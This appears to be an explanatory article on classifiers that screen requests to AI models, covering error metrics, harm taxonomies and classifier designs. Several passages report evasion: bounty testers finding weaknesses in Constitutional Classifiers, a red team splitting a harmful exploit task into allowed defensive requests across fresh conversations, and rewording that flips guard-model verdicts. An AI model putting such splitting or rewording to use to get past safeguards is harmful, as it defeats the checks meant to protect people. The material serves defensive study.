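# Classifying requests by topic for safety before an AI model answers: accuracy and evasion

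## What a request classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A request classifier is software, usually a small language model, that labels a user's request to an AI model before that model answers. Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, but this training sometimes fails, so the companies also run classifiers, which can catch some of the failures.

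A request includes the user's message, the earlier conversation, attached files and any text the service has fetched from the web or from stored memory, because the main model acts on all of it. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists memory, connected apps, search results and files among the things Anthropic's classifiers review, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

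### One request from arrival to answer

Take a nursing student who uploads a lecture handout to a chat service and asks why the flu vaccine changes every year. Suppose the service uses the two-step design in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card of July 2025. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.)

The question and the handout first go to a fast classifier that only checks whether the text relates to biology. Because it does, the service flags the conversation for a slower model to examine more closely. If the student had asked for a bread recipe, the biological screening would have ended at this first check.

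The main model now writes its explanation of how flu viruses mutate. The slower model, which works through a written policy step by step, compares that explanation with a taxonomy of biological threats. The taxonomy ranges from general scientific explanations that would not enable anybody to run an experiment, at the mild end, to help with weapons, at the dangerous end. The flu explanation belongs at the mild end, so the student gets to read it. OpenAI scanned user messages, calls to external tools and the final output in this way, so a long task is screened many times.

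### The topic label and the safety verdict

The two steps answer different questions. The topic label records what a request is about, and the safety verdict records whether the model may answer it. All four combinations occur:

| | The model may answer | The service should block |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | Why does the flu vaccine change every year? | A request for help getting a DNA order past a supplier's safety screening |
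| **Any other topic** | How long should bread dough rise? | A request for an email that poses as a bank to obtain card numbers |

A topic label does not establish whether a request is harmful. Fraud is the clearest example, because a fraudulent message can take the form of a rental advertisement, an invoice or an appeal for medical research, and so can fall under any topic. Harmless requests also often fall under topics associated with harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on a classifier it built, points out that a label such as "cyber" or "self-harm" does little to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because security staff and people looking for support use the same vocabulary as attackers and people encouraging harm.

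Developers combine the two decisions in different ways. OpenAI classifies the topic first and uses it to decide which conversations get the slower check. HaloGuard produces a verdict and the policy category it falls under in one pass. A developer can also act on the topic alone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it diverted most biology and chemistry requests from its new model, Claude Fable 5, to a weaker one. The classifier then does not have to judge whether a request is harmful, but harmless biology questions are also sent to the weaker model.

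### Screening before, during and after the answer

A classifier can assign a topic label from the request alone, since a question about flu is about biology whatever the reply is. A safety verdict is harder to reach before the model replies. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that a guard model (a language model that gives safety verdicts) may have to perform. Prompt moderation means judging whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation means judging whether the response is unsafe, given the request.

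HaloGuard screens requests only before the main model answers. A blocked request uses no computing time on the main model and produces no harmful text. Early screening matters even more when the model works as an agent that sends emails or changes files, because actions are harder to undo than text is to withdraw. The drawbacks are that the classifier must run on every request, including harmless ones, and that this delays the start of the answer somewhat.

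A classifier that reads only the request cannot take the main model's answer into account. This limitation matters most for dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A question about growing a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory, and the reply might be a textbook paragraph or a working protocol. OpenAI argues in its *GPT-5* system card that a yes-or-no boundary based on the user's intent suits such cases badly, because a general answer can be safe where a sufficiently detailed one is not. The classifier has to predict how detailed the answer will be. It may also block a request that the main model would have refused anyway, which gains nothing.

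Screening during generation removes much of the guesswork but is harder to build. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and chat services usually stream them to the user as they appear, so the classifier has to produce a new score every few tokens. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic faced this difficulty with the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Both were more accurate when they produced their verdict by predicting the next word, as a language model does. For the answers, the team chose a less accurate design, an added layer that outputs a number, because it made streaming simpler to build.

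The answer classifier in that system did not receive the request, and some answers look innocent without it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It assesses the request, then assesses the answer in batches together with the request. It needed about 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model now processed the answers. The team set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats and offered testers bounties for getting past them. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate.

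Two is a small number to draw conclusions from, since the testers would have found only about four at the older system's rate. A later, cheaper version that also read both sides had 5 in 569,000, where the older rate would have given about eleven, so the advantage is probably real. But by then the testers had different questions and a different bounty scheme, so the comparison is imperfect.

Much of the computation used for screening during generation goes to having a second model read everything the first one writes. A probe avoids this. It is a small classifier that computes a score from the main model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues combined probes with a classifier that reads the text only in suspicious cases, which cut the computation to less than a fortieth of what their exchange classifier had needed. OpenAI's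 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that also use activations. If the pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the service pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers again for each one.

A classifier that waits for the complete answer has the most evidence, but the service must then either hold the text back until the check finishes, which keeps the user waiting, or show it and risk having to withdraw it. OpenAI listed a similar remaining risk for ChatGPT agent, whose users might briefly see disallowed material in a summary of the model's reasoning before the system blocks the final answer. When an answer is stopped partway, Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers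 to discard the partial text, which they still pay for.

### Counting the errors

Counting a classifier's errors requires knowing which refusals came from the classifier. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases for developers. When a classifier cuts off an answer, the response includes a special stop code. A request that fails a technical or copyright check returns an error, and a refusal by the main model arrives as ordinary text. A user of a chat app may not be able to tell a classifier's refusal from the main model's.

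Suppose, then, that a service sends 1,000 requests through its classifier and that experts afterwards judge every one of them. The figures are invented:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Harmless** | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| **Total** | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, which in the table is 45 of 50, or 90%. The other five are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 45 of 64, or about 70%. About three in ten flags are therefore mistakes, even though the classifier flags only 2% of harmless requests. A vendor may prefer to quote the false positive rate because it makes the classifier look more accurate.

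Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 97.6% in this table, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 95%. The gap narrows further as the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, falls. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. A self-harm classifier that never flagged anything would have been right 99.96% of the time. The team had the same problem when it audited the people who labelled its data, because agreement between labellers and auditors looked high only because there were few difficult cases. It switched to auditing samples that were probably harmful, and to a score called F1, which combines precision and recall and ignores the harmless requests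 that passed correctly. In the table above, F1 is 0.79.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a request is flagged. For example, Lek and colleagues calculate how probable a text is assuming it is unsafe and assuming it is safe, and flag it when the first probability is higher. An operator could choose a different threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones.

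OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent show how differently the same kind of error can weigh in the two decisions. For the topic classifier, the company picked a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content:

| Decision in ChatGPT agent | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this about biology? | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Is this dangerous biology? | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

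About a quarter of what the first classifier passed on as biology was something else. This does little harm, since it only gives the slower model some unnecessary work. But when the slower model wrongly flags a request, a user loses a legitimate answer, and on this test roughly one in three of its flags was wrong. Biology content that the first classifier misses never reaches the slower model, so improving the slower model would not help catch it.

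The two rows are not directly comparable because OpenAI tested the models on different material. It tested the topic classifier on material resembling everyday traffic, with machine-made labels. For the slower model it used hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline questions that biology experts labelled by hand. The results would differ on ordinary traffic, and precision in particular would depend on the share of harmful requests.

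Published results often leave out one of the three rates or measure something slightly different. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. These results, a recall of 82.9% and a false positive rate of 4.7%, describe the model and its classifiers together, because the test also counted the model's own evasive replies as refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Nobody had sorted that traffic into harmful and harmless requests, so the exact false positive rate is unknown, but it is at most about 0.05% if nearly all the traffic is harmless. The flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed.

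Developers do not all mean the same thing by a false positive. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity, under which its classifiers deliberately continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. It reserves "false positives" for uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". If 9 of the 19 harmless requests flagged in the invented table fell inside such a margin, the developer could report ten false positives and a rate of about 1%, although 19 harmless requests went unanswered. The distinction helps engineers check whether the classifier follows its policy. Measuring how often harmless work is stopped requires counting the harmless requests inside the margin too, as the false positive rate defined here does.

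### From keyword lists to classifiers for biology and cybersecurity

The earliest filters were lists of forbidden words, which are fast and need little compute but block historians as well as extremists. OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, by Markov and colleagues, replaced the list with a trained classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Its training data included real traffic because models trained on public datasets did poorly on what users actually sent. In December 2023, Inan and colleagues at Meta published *Llama Guard* (2023), which gave a language model a list of risk categories and instructed it to classify both requests and answers. Many later guard models adopted this approach. These early systems are now dated, but guard models can still, to some extent, react to wording rather than meaning, as word lists did. Lek and colleagues show an example in which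 moving the phrase "credit card details" to another place in a request flipped a guard model's verdict.

From 2025 the leading laboratories turned to a narrower and more dangerous set of subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* appeared that January. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reported that OpenAI had put a monitor for biological and chemical prompts on its o3 and o4-mini models. By July, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), every member of that industry body had included automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in its safety framework. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, keeps the two-step design of ChatGPT agent and applies it to cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. Developers outside the large laboratories can download HaloGuard,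 whose smaller version has 0.8 billion parameters, and run it in front of their own models.

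## Drawing the line between topics and between allowed and blocked requests

Before developers train a request classifier, they have to decide what it should flag. They divide requests in three main ways: by the kind of harm an answer could lead to, by subject, and by the action the user wants help with. The choice can change whether a request is blocked. If a farmer asks how to store a toxic pesticide safely, a classifier based on kinds of harm would probably allow the question, because the answer doesn't help anyone commit a crime or build a weapon. A classifier that blocks toxicology as a subject would block it. A classifier based on the action would allow it, because storing a poison safely protects people.

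### Dividing by kind of harm

Most guard models that developers can download sort requests by kind of harm. The first Llama Guard had six categories, according to *Opir* (2026), a paper on a competing classifier. Llama Guard 3 has 14, which follow a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons, as *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) notes. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reprints the list for the version that also reads images. Four of its entries show how broad the categories are:

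| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, powerful explosives |
| Non-violent crimes | Personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes |
| Specialized advice | Financial, medical and legal advice, guidance on unsafe activities |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide, self-injury, disordered eating |

A list like this catches harm under any topic, including the fraudulent rental advertisement that a subject rule would miss. But it doesn't define when a request becomes harmful. For example, the category "cyber crimes" doesn't specify whether a user may scan a server for weaknesses. Some entries are also close to being topics. A classifier that applied them literally would block a parent's question about the signs of an eating disorder as self-harm, and a question about a medicine's side effects as specialized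 advice.

The lists also differ a good deal. Google's ShieldGemma has four categories and the Allen Institute's WildGuard has 13, while Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 has 12 main categories and nine finer ones. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with 27 categories and more than 80 types of risk, including politically sensitive content and animal abuse.

This makes it hard to say which guard model is best. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) could not directly compare rival guard models' scores with its own model's because their categories did not match. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, found that WildGuard agreed well with the Aegis test data but was far too strict on OpenAI's moderation data. WildGuard was the same in both tests, but the labels followed different policies. SingGuard's developers try to avoid the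 problem by letting each operator narrow, widen or replace the rules while the classifier is running.

### Dividing by subject

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why Anthropic drew its line by subject when it diverted Claude Fable 5's biology requests to a weaker model. Legitimate research sometimes requires dangerous steps. For example, the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril first isolated the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims can exploit this by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research. A rule based on subject is hard to evade this way because it blocks the ordinary research too.

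The original rule sent people's everyday questions to the weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier constitution, the written rules from which it generates the classifier's training data, to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses. It wanted users to be able to ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. If the mix of requests stayed the same, Anthropic later let Fable 5 answer most of the requests that the original rule had stopped.

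Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers cannot use Fable 5 for much of their research. Blocking by subject also does nothing about harm in subjects the developer did not choose. It makes the most sense for a few fields where one success by a malicious user could be catastrophic.

### Dividing by the action

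A developer can also look at what the user wants to do. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set that crosses seven domains of harm, such as hazardous substances and fraud, with six kinds of help: explaining, recommending, planning, troubleshooting, improving something, and transforming text the user supplies.

An action rule can block requests for a procedure while still allowing students and historians to get an explanation. Used alone, it blocks far too much, because making soap and making a nerve agent are the same kind of action. It can also let too much through. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 language models each task in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version, and counted a model as safe on the task only if all three answers were safe. The models did best on requests for plans and procedures. They did significantly worse on explanations and troubleshooting,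 where an answer can reveal how something works or why it fails without giving any instructions. A classifier therefore cannot safely pass every request that begins with "explain". The result does not prove that explanations are the more dangerous kind of help, since the models may have had more training in refusing procedures.

### Anthropic's four tiers for cybersecurity

In July 2026 Anthropic published the policy behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. It takes one subject and sorts the actions within it into four tiers, mainly according to whether they help attackers or defenders more:

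| Tier | Examples | Why they are there | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, getting past antivirus software | They offer attackers far more than defenders, or the potential harm is very high | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Security professionals do this daily, but the work imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
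| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Most use is defensive | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | They improve security with almost no chance of abuse | Allow |

A technique's tier depends only partly on whether defenders use it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise getting past antivirus software and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks.

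Some of the boundaries are narrow. Debugging malware is prohibited, while general debugging and reverse engineering malware are benign, even though all three requests could include the same file. Fraud without malware, cheating in games and automated puzzle-solving to get past website checks fall outside the cybersecurity policy. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

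Searching for vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could use, originally fell into two tiers. The search was low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, because defenders gain from fixing what attackers can discover anyway. Otherwise, it was high-risk. This reasoning is sensible, but the rule is hard for a classifier to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

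For its later models, Anthropic uses a distinction that is easier to see in the request. With Opus 5, it began allowing everyone to search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, while still blocking searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that computers run. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the same rule applies to that stronger model. Anthropic argues that defenders normally have the source code of their own software, whereas attackers often have only the binary. It accepts that some people examine binaries for innocent reasons and that its classifiers will block them. The distinction also offers little protection for open-source software, whose code attackers can read as easily as its maintainers can. For that software, the main barrier is that Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw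 into a break-in.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before, partly because this change moved the line. The rest of the improvement therefore came from classifiers that apply the line better. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research were still blocked.

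### Crossing subject with action in chemistry

In chemistry, the danger of an action depends on the substance, so the action alone is little help in deciding whether to allow a request. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assesses the compound and the action separately and combines the results only when it decides whether to proceed.

A small language model sorts each request into one of four action classes. Descriptive requests ask for information about a compound and protective ones ask how to stay safe from it. Transformative requests ask for help making or altering it, and acquisition requests ask for help obtaining it. Shao and colleagues call these last two classes operational. Meanwhile, a second part of the system looks the compound up in official registries, compares its structure and physical properties with those of known risk compounds, and predicts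 its effect on 12 targets in the human body. The routing rule then works in this order:

1. If the system cannot process the input or reach a clear prediction, it holds the request for human review.
2. If the request is descriptive or protective, the system allows it, however dangerous the compound. (It must reach this result on two wordings of the request.)
3. If the request is operational and the compound is listed or flagged, the system intercepts it.
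4. If the request is operational and nothing flags the compound, the system allows it, unless the evidence is incomplete or the two wordings gave different results. In those cases it holds the request for review.

The main test paired 64 request templates with 492 compounds. US authorities placed 82 of the compounds under legal control after 2016, and the other 410 were reference compounds.

| Request | Number | Intercepted | Held for review | Allowed |
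|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make or obtain a risk compound | 2,624 | 2,464 | 160 | 0 |
| Make or obtain a reference compound | 13,120 | 544 | 2,752 | 9,824 |
| Describe any compound or protect against it | 15,744 | 45 | 224 | 15,475 |

The system intercepted 93.9% of the operational requests about risk compounds and held the rest, so none went through automatically. It allowed 98.3% of the descriptive and protective requests and 74.9% of the operational requests about reference compounds.

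These counts also show what each half of the rule would have done alone. If the system had ignored the action and stopped every request about a compound that it flagged or could not resolve, it would have stopped about 9,200 harmless requests. If it had ignored the compound and stopped every request that looked operational, it would have stopped about 13,400. The combined rule stopped 3,565 harmless requests, and all three rules would have caught every dangerous request in the test.

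Most of the remaining needless stops happened because the system could not confirm a compound's identity or source. The system made few mistakes about language. All 269 descriptive requests that it stopped came from two templates, one about the approval form for acquiring a sample and one about editing an existing text. Both contain words such as "acquire" but don't ask for help acquiring anything.

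The results would probably be worse in ordinary use. The requests came from 64 fixed templates whose wording the team had examined during development, and real users write in many more ways. Official registries contributed to the flags for 59 of the 77 intercepted risk compounds, but they help little with a drug that no authority has listed yet. In a separate test, the team gave the system only the records that existed before each compound came under control. The system intercepted 67.4% of the operational requests about these compounds and held the rest. But it also stopped every operational request about the reference compounds, holding nearly all of them for review.

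Three general-purpose guard models did not distinguish requests about 13 risk compounds from requests about 13 harmless ones, when tested in various wordings and languages. Nvidia's Nemotron classifier passed 99% of both groups. Llama Guard blocked more requests, but it passed 74% of those about risk compounds and only 66% of those about harmless ones. Many main models did not make up for this failure. Across 22 models, three-quarters of the answers to operational requests about risk compounds contained substantive help.

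### When identical requests have different purposes

Better categories cannot help a classifier that reads only the text distinguish between people who send the same request for different reasons. Suppose a hospital's security engineer and a criminal paste the same program into a chat and ask for an exploit in exactly the same words. The classifier receives the same input both times. Flagging at random does not help, because a classifier that flags this text 30% of the time stops 30% of the criminals and 30% of the engineers who send it. For any one text, recall and the false positive rate are therefore equal, however good the classifier is.

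Now suppose that 100,000 people send this text and that 1 in 1,000 of them means harm:

| Rule for this text | Harmful askers stopped | Harmless askers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Block everyone | 100 of 100 | 99,900 of 99,900 |
| Block half at random | 50 of 100 | 49,950 of 99,900 |
| Block nobody | 0 of 100 | 0 of 99,900 |

Blocking everyone turns away 999 harmless people for each harmful one. This is worthwhile only if refusing one malicious person prevents more than 999 times the harm done by refusing one legitimate person. Only the harm that the answer adds to what the malicious person could do anyway counts, which is why Anthropic's original policy was to consider whether other models could find the same flaw. Refusing to write a scam email probably doesn't meet this standard, because the sender could write a passable one without help. Refusing serious help with a biological weapon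 plausibly does, which is the argument for Anthropic's initial decision to block nearly all biology requests.

Malicious and legitimate users rarely send identical text, which is why classifiers are useful. The argument above applies only to requests that both groups might send. People can easily recognise a request's purpose when it is in the text. Uppaal and colleagues had four annotators check their test set, in which each task appears with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. The annotators judged the purpose correct for all of the harmless and malicious requests and for 97.8% of the ambiguous ones.

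Someone who expects to be blocked can leave out the purpose of a request. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests, each of which the policy allowed. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. Only four of the ten sessions led to a working exploit, and each time the testers needed a second, weaker model to complete the attack. Still, the classifier could not have flagged the split requests one by one without also flagging the same requests from ordinary users.

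### What identity and history add

The best reply to the identical-text argument is that a service can use more than the text of a request. Anthropic makes this point in its policy on the high-risk tier, where the question that separates legitimate cases from harmful ones is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Suppose, in the example above, that half of the harmless askers can prove that they work in security and that only 2 of the 100 malicious ones can fake such proof. If the service answers those with proof and blocks everyone else, it still stops 98 malicious people but turns away 49,950 harmless ones instead of 99,900. This is a large gain, though students, hobbyists and others without credentials are still blocked. Anthropic offers vetted professionals this kind of access.

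A user's history can help too. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* describes OpenAI's finding that a person would need weeks or months of questions to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of prolonged misuse as well as single dangerous requests. A service can learn much more about a person from fifty questions that follow the steps of a weapons programme than from one question about growing a virus. But it must be able to connect the questions, and in one of the Trajectory Labs sessions, the testers spread the work over fresh conversations.

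A service can also give both askers the same limited answer, so it doesn't have to guess who is asking. According to Teran, OpenAI usually answers in general terms when a request falls in the middle level of its biology content, which could be dangerous but has legitimate uses. However, Uppaal and colleagues found that when requests were ambiguous, high-level answers on the original topic were often still unsafe. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that.

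### How often people disagree about the line

Developers need people, or models imitating them, to label example requests as allowed or blocked. The labellers' agreement depends heavily on the examples. Researchers usually report agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Annotators agree closely on requests that weren't chosen for difficulty, but less on borderline ones. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators gave the same verdict on 94.4% of 500 requests, with a kappa of 0.82. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected requests from WildGuard's data that their own classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful, then asked people to infer the user's purpose and label each request.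 Kappa between these annotators was only 0.55. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the requests, so a classifier that reproduced the new labels perfectly would score 72% against the originals. Most of the conflicts were among requests written to mislead a classifier.

Labels also change when people see the answer as well as the request. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared existing labels for requests with two people's judgements of 1,050 complete exchanges. The request labels agreed with one person 61% of the time and with the other 57%. Most of the mismatches arose because models had answered malicious requests safely. They reflect the difference between judging a request and judging an exchange more than disagreement between labellers. But the two people also differed from each other, with one marking 161 exchanges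 as harmful and the other 103.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses examples on which AI labellers disagreed to distinguish three causes. Sometimes a labeller misapplies the task, for instance by judging the request when told to judge the answer. Sometimes the policy is unclear, as with a dangerous request in a hypothetical scenario. Sometimes the labellers have different values, for example about whether information on sexual behaviour is acceptable. Better instructions should reduce the first problem, and a more detailed policy should reduce the second. The third remains even when all the labellers understand the policy, so the operator has to choose between the conflicting values.

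Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a classifier that labels requests safe, unsafe or "Controversial". The third label is for requests that could reasonably be judged safe or unsafe depending on the context or the policy. A children's service can treat these requests as unsafe while a research tool allows them, and neither has to retrain the classifier.

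## Choosing and training the classifier

Once a developer has settled the rules, they need a system that can apply them to every request. Of the five main designs, some recognise little more than a request's subject, while others can follow a written policy closely but are too slow to run on all traffic.

### Semantic clusters

A simple way to label a new request by topic is to compare it with past ones. An embedding model first turns the request into a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

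To find the topics, the developer embeds a large sample of past requests and runs a clustering algorithm. The best-known one, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each request to the nearest. It then moves each centre to the average of its requests and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. Somebody reads a few requests from each cluster and names the cluster. The service then gives each new request the topic of the nearest centre, or records "none of these" if that centre is too far away.

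Take a toy example with only two numbers in each vector. A user asks how long cooked rice can stand before it causes food poisoning, and the embedding model places the question at (0.8, 0.6). All the vectors here have length 1, so the cosine is simply the sum of the products:

| Centre | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| Cooking (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |

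The service files the food-poisoning question under cooking. This is harmless in itself, but if only biology requests get a closer check, a dangerous question in the same position would not get one. If the service assigns no topic to questions that score below 0.7 for both topics, a question about mortgages at (−0.6, 0.8) would get no topic, because it would score −0.60 and 0.28. The food-poisoning question scores above 0.7 for both topics, so a cautious service could give it both labels instead of only the nearest.

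A cut-off works best when the texts it has to separate score far apart. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how Astroware used one to clean its classifier's training data. The company had asked models to translate harmful requests, but they sometimes refused, and a refusal in Swahili got past a filter that looked for English phrases. Astroware therefore embedded every translation and dropped those whose cosine similarity with any of 16 typical refusals exceeded 0.72. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered. Topics overlap much more than this. Food poisoning, for example, belongs to both biology and cooking.

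Clustering needs no labelled examples, and each request takes one pass through a small model and a quick comparison with each cluster's centre. However, clustering typically misses the purpose of a request. An arsonist and a fire investigator may both ask about accelerants, and their questions will probably land close together. Clusters are therefore useful for labelling topics and finding out what people ask about, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a request is safe.

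### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and produces numbers instead of a written reply. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The encoder scores each possible label separately.

GLiGuard's input is a list of labels, each preceded by a special marker, followed by the request. The encoder computes a vector for each marker that depends on both the label and the request, and a small network turns this vector into a score. The probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1. Each of the 14 harm categories gets its own probability, so one request can count as both fraud and a privacy violation. GLiGuard flags a request if "unsafe" is more probable than "safe" or if the probability of any harm category reaches 0.5.

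The second condition raised GLiGuard's average F1 on five collections of test requests from 87.0 to 87.7 (out of 100). The gains came mainly from two collections of mostly clearly harmful requests, where extra flags are usually right. On OpenAI's moderation data, which has many borderline cases, F1 fell from 73.0 to 69.0. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless should probably leave the condition out.

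GLiGuard's average was only 1.7 points below that of the best guard model in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters. GLiGuard is also much faster. On one data-centre GPU, it took 26 milliseconds to classify a short request and 73 for one of 1,024 tokens, while Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426 and 486. Size explains only part of the difference. Google's ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters but took 85 milliseconds on the short request, because it answers with a single "Yes" or "No" while Qwen3Guard writes out a structured verdict. The larger models were also run on a general research library, and running them on software built for heavy traffic would probably narrow the gap.

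GLiGuard's typical mistake is to react to single words. It flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories, where most of the text is harmless. Some of its apparent errors came from doubtful labels in the test data, which, for example, listed "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe. Operators can drop categories they don't need by removing them from the input, but Zaratiana and colleagues have not yet tested how well GLiGuard works with categories other than its own.

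### Generative guard models

Most guard models write their verdict as text. HaloGuard chooses among 75 labels, each of which combines a verdict with a policy category. If p(ℓ | x) is the probability that the model would write label ℓ after reading request x, the rule is

label(x) = the ℓ for which p(ℓ | x) is highest.

The service then reduces the label to "safe" or "unsafe" and can use its probability as a confidence score.

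Choosing the single most probable label can miss a harmful request that fits several categories. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to a safe label, 0.30 to "unsafe, illegal drugs" and 0.30 to "unsafe, self-harm". The classifier picks the safe label, although the probabilities of the two harmful labels add up to 0.60. HaloGuard also has a separate threshold for each label, which can catch such a request if the threshold for either harmful label is below 0.30.

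HaloGuard's smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven test sets, ahead of all eight rival guard models in Astroware's comparison. It flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The version with 4 billion parameters reached about 92, but it isn't clear from the technical report whether it missed fewer harmful requests or flagged fewer harmless ones. One table gives it a false positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, and another gives 3.5% and 9.6%. A buyer who wants fewer misses therefore cannot tell whether the larger model is worth its extra cost.

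Long inputs cost more to classify and produce more errors. Astroware suggests splitting a 10,000-token document into about four overlapping windows and flagging the whole document if any window is flagged. If each window had a false positive rate of 4.3% and the errors were independent, about 16% of harmless documents of this length would be flagged.

Like small encoders, generative guard models can latch onto a suspicious phrase. Lek and colleagues tried to prevent this in their model, LLaDA-Guard, by changing what it has to predict. It hides some of the words in a request and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the request is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is

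s = log p(request | unsafe) − log p(request | safe).

If a request is four times as likely to occur among harmful requests as among harmless ones, s is log 4, or about 1.39, and the model's output is an 80% probability of harm. This assumes that harmful and harmless requests are equally common. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.4%, so an operator should not treat the model's output as the chance that a real user means harm.

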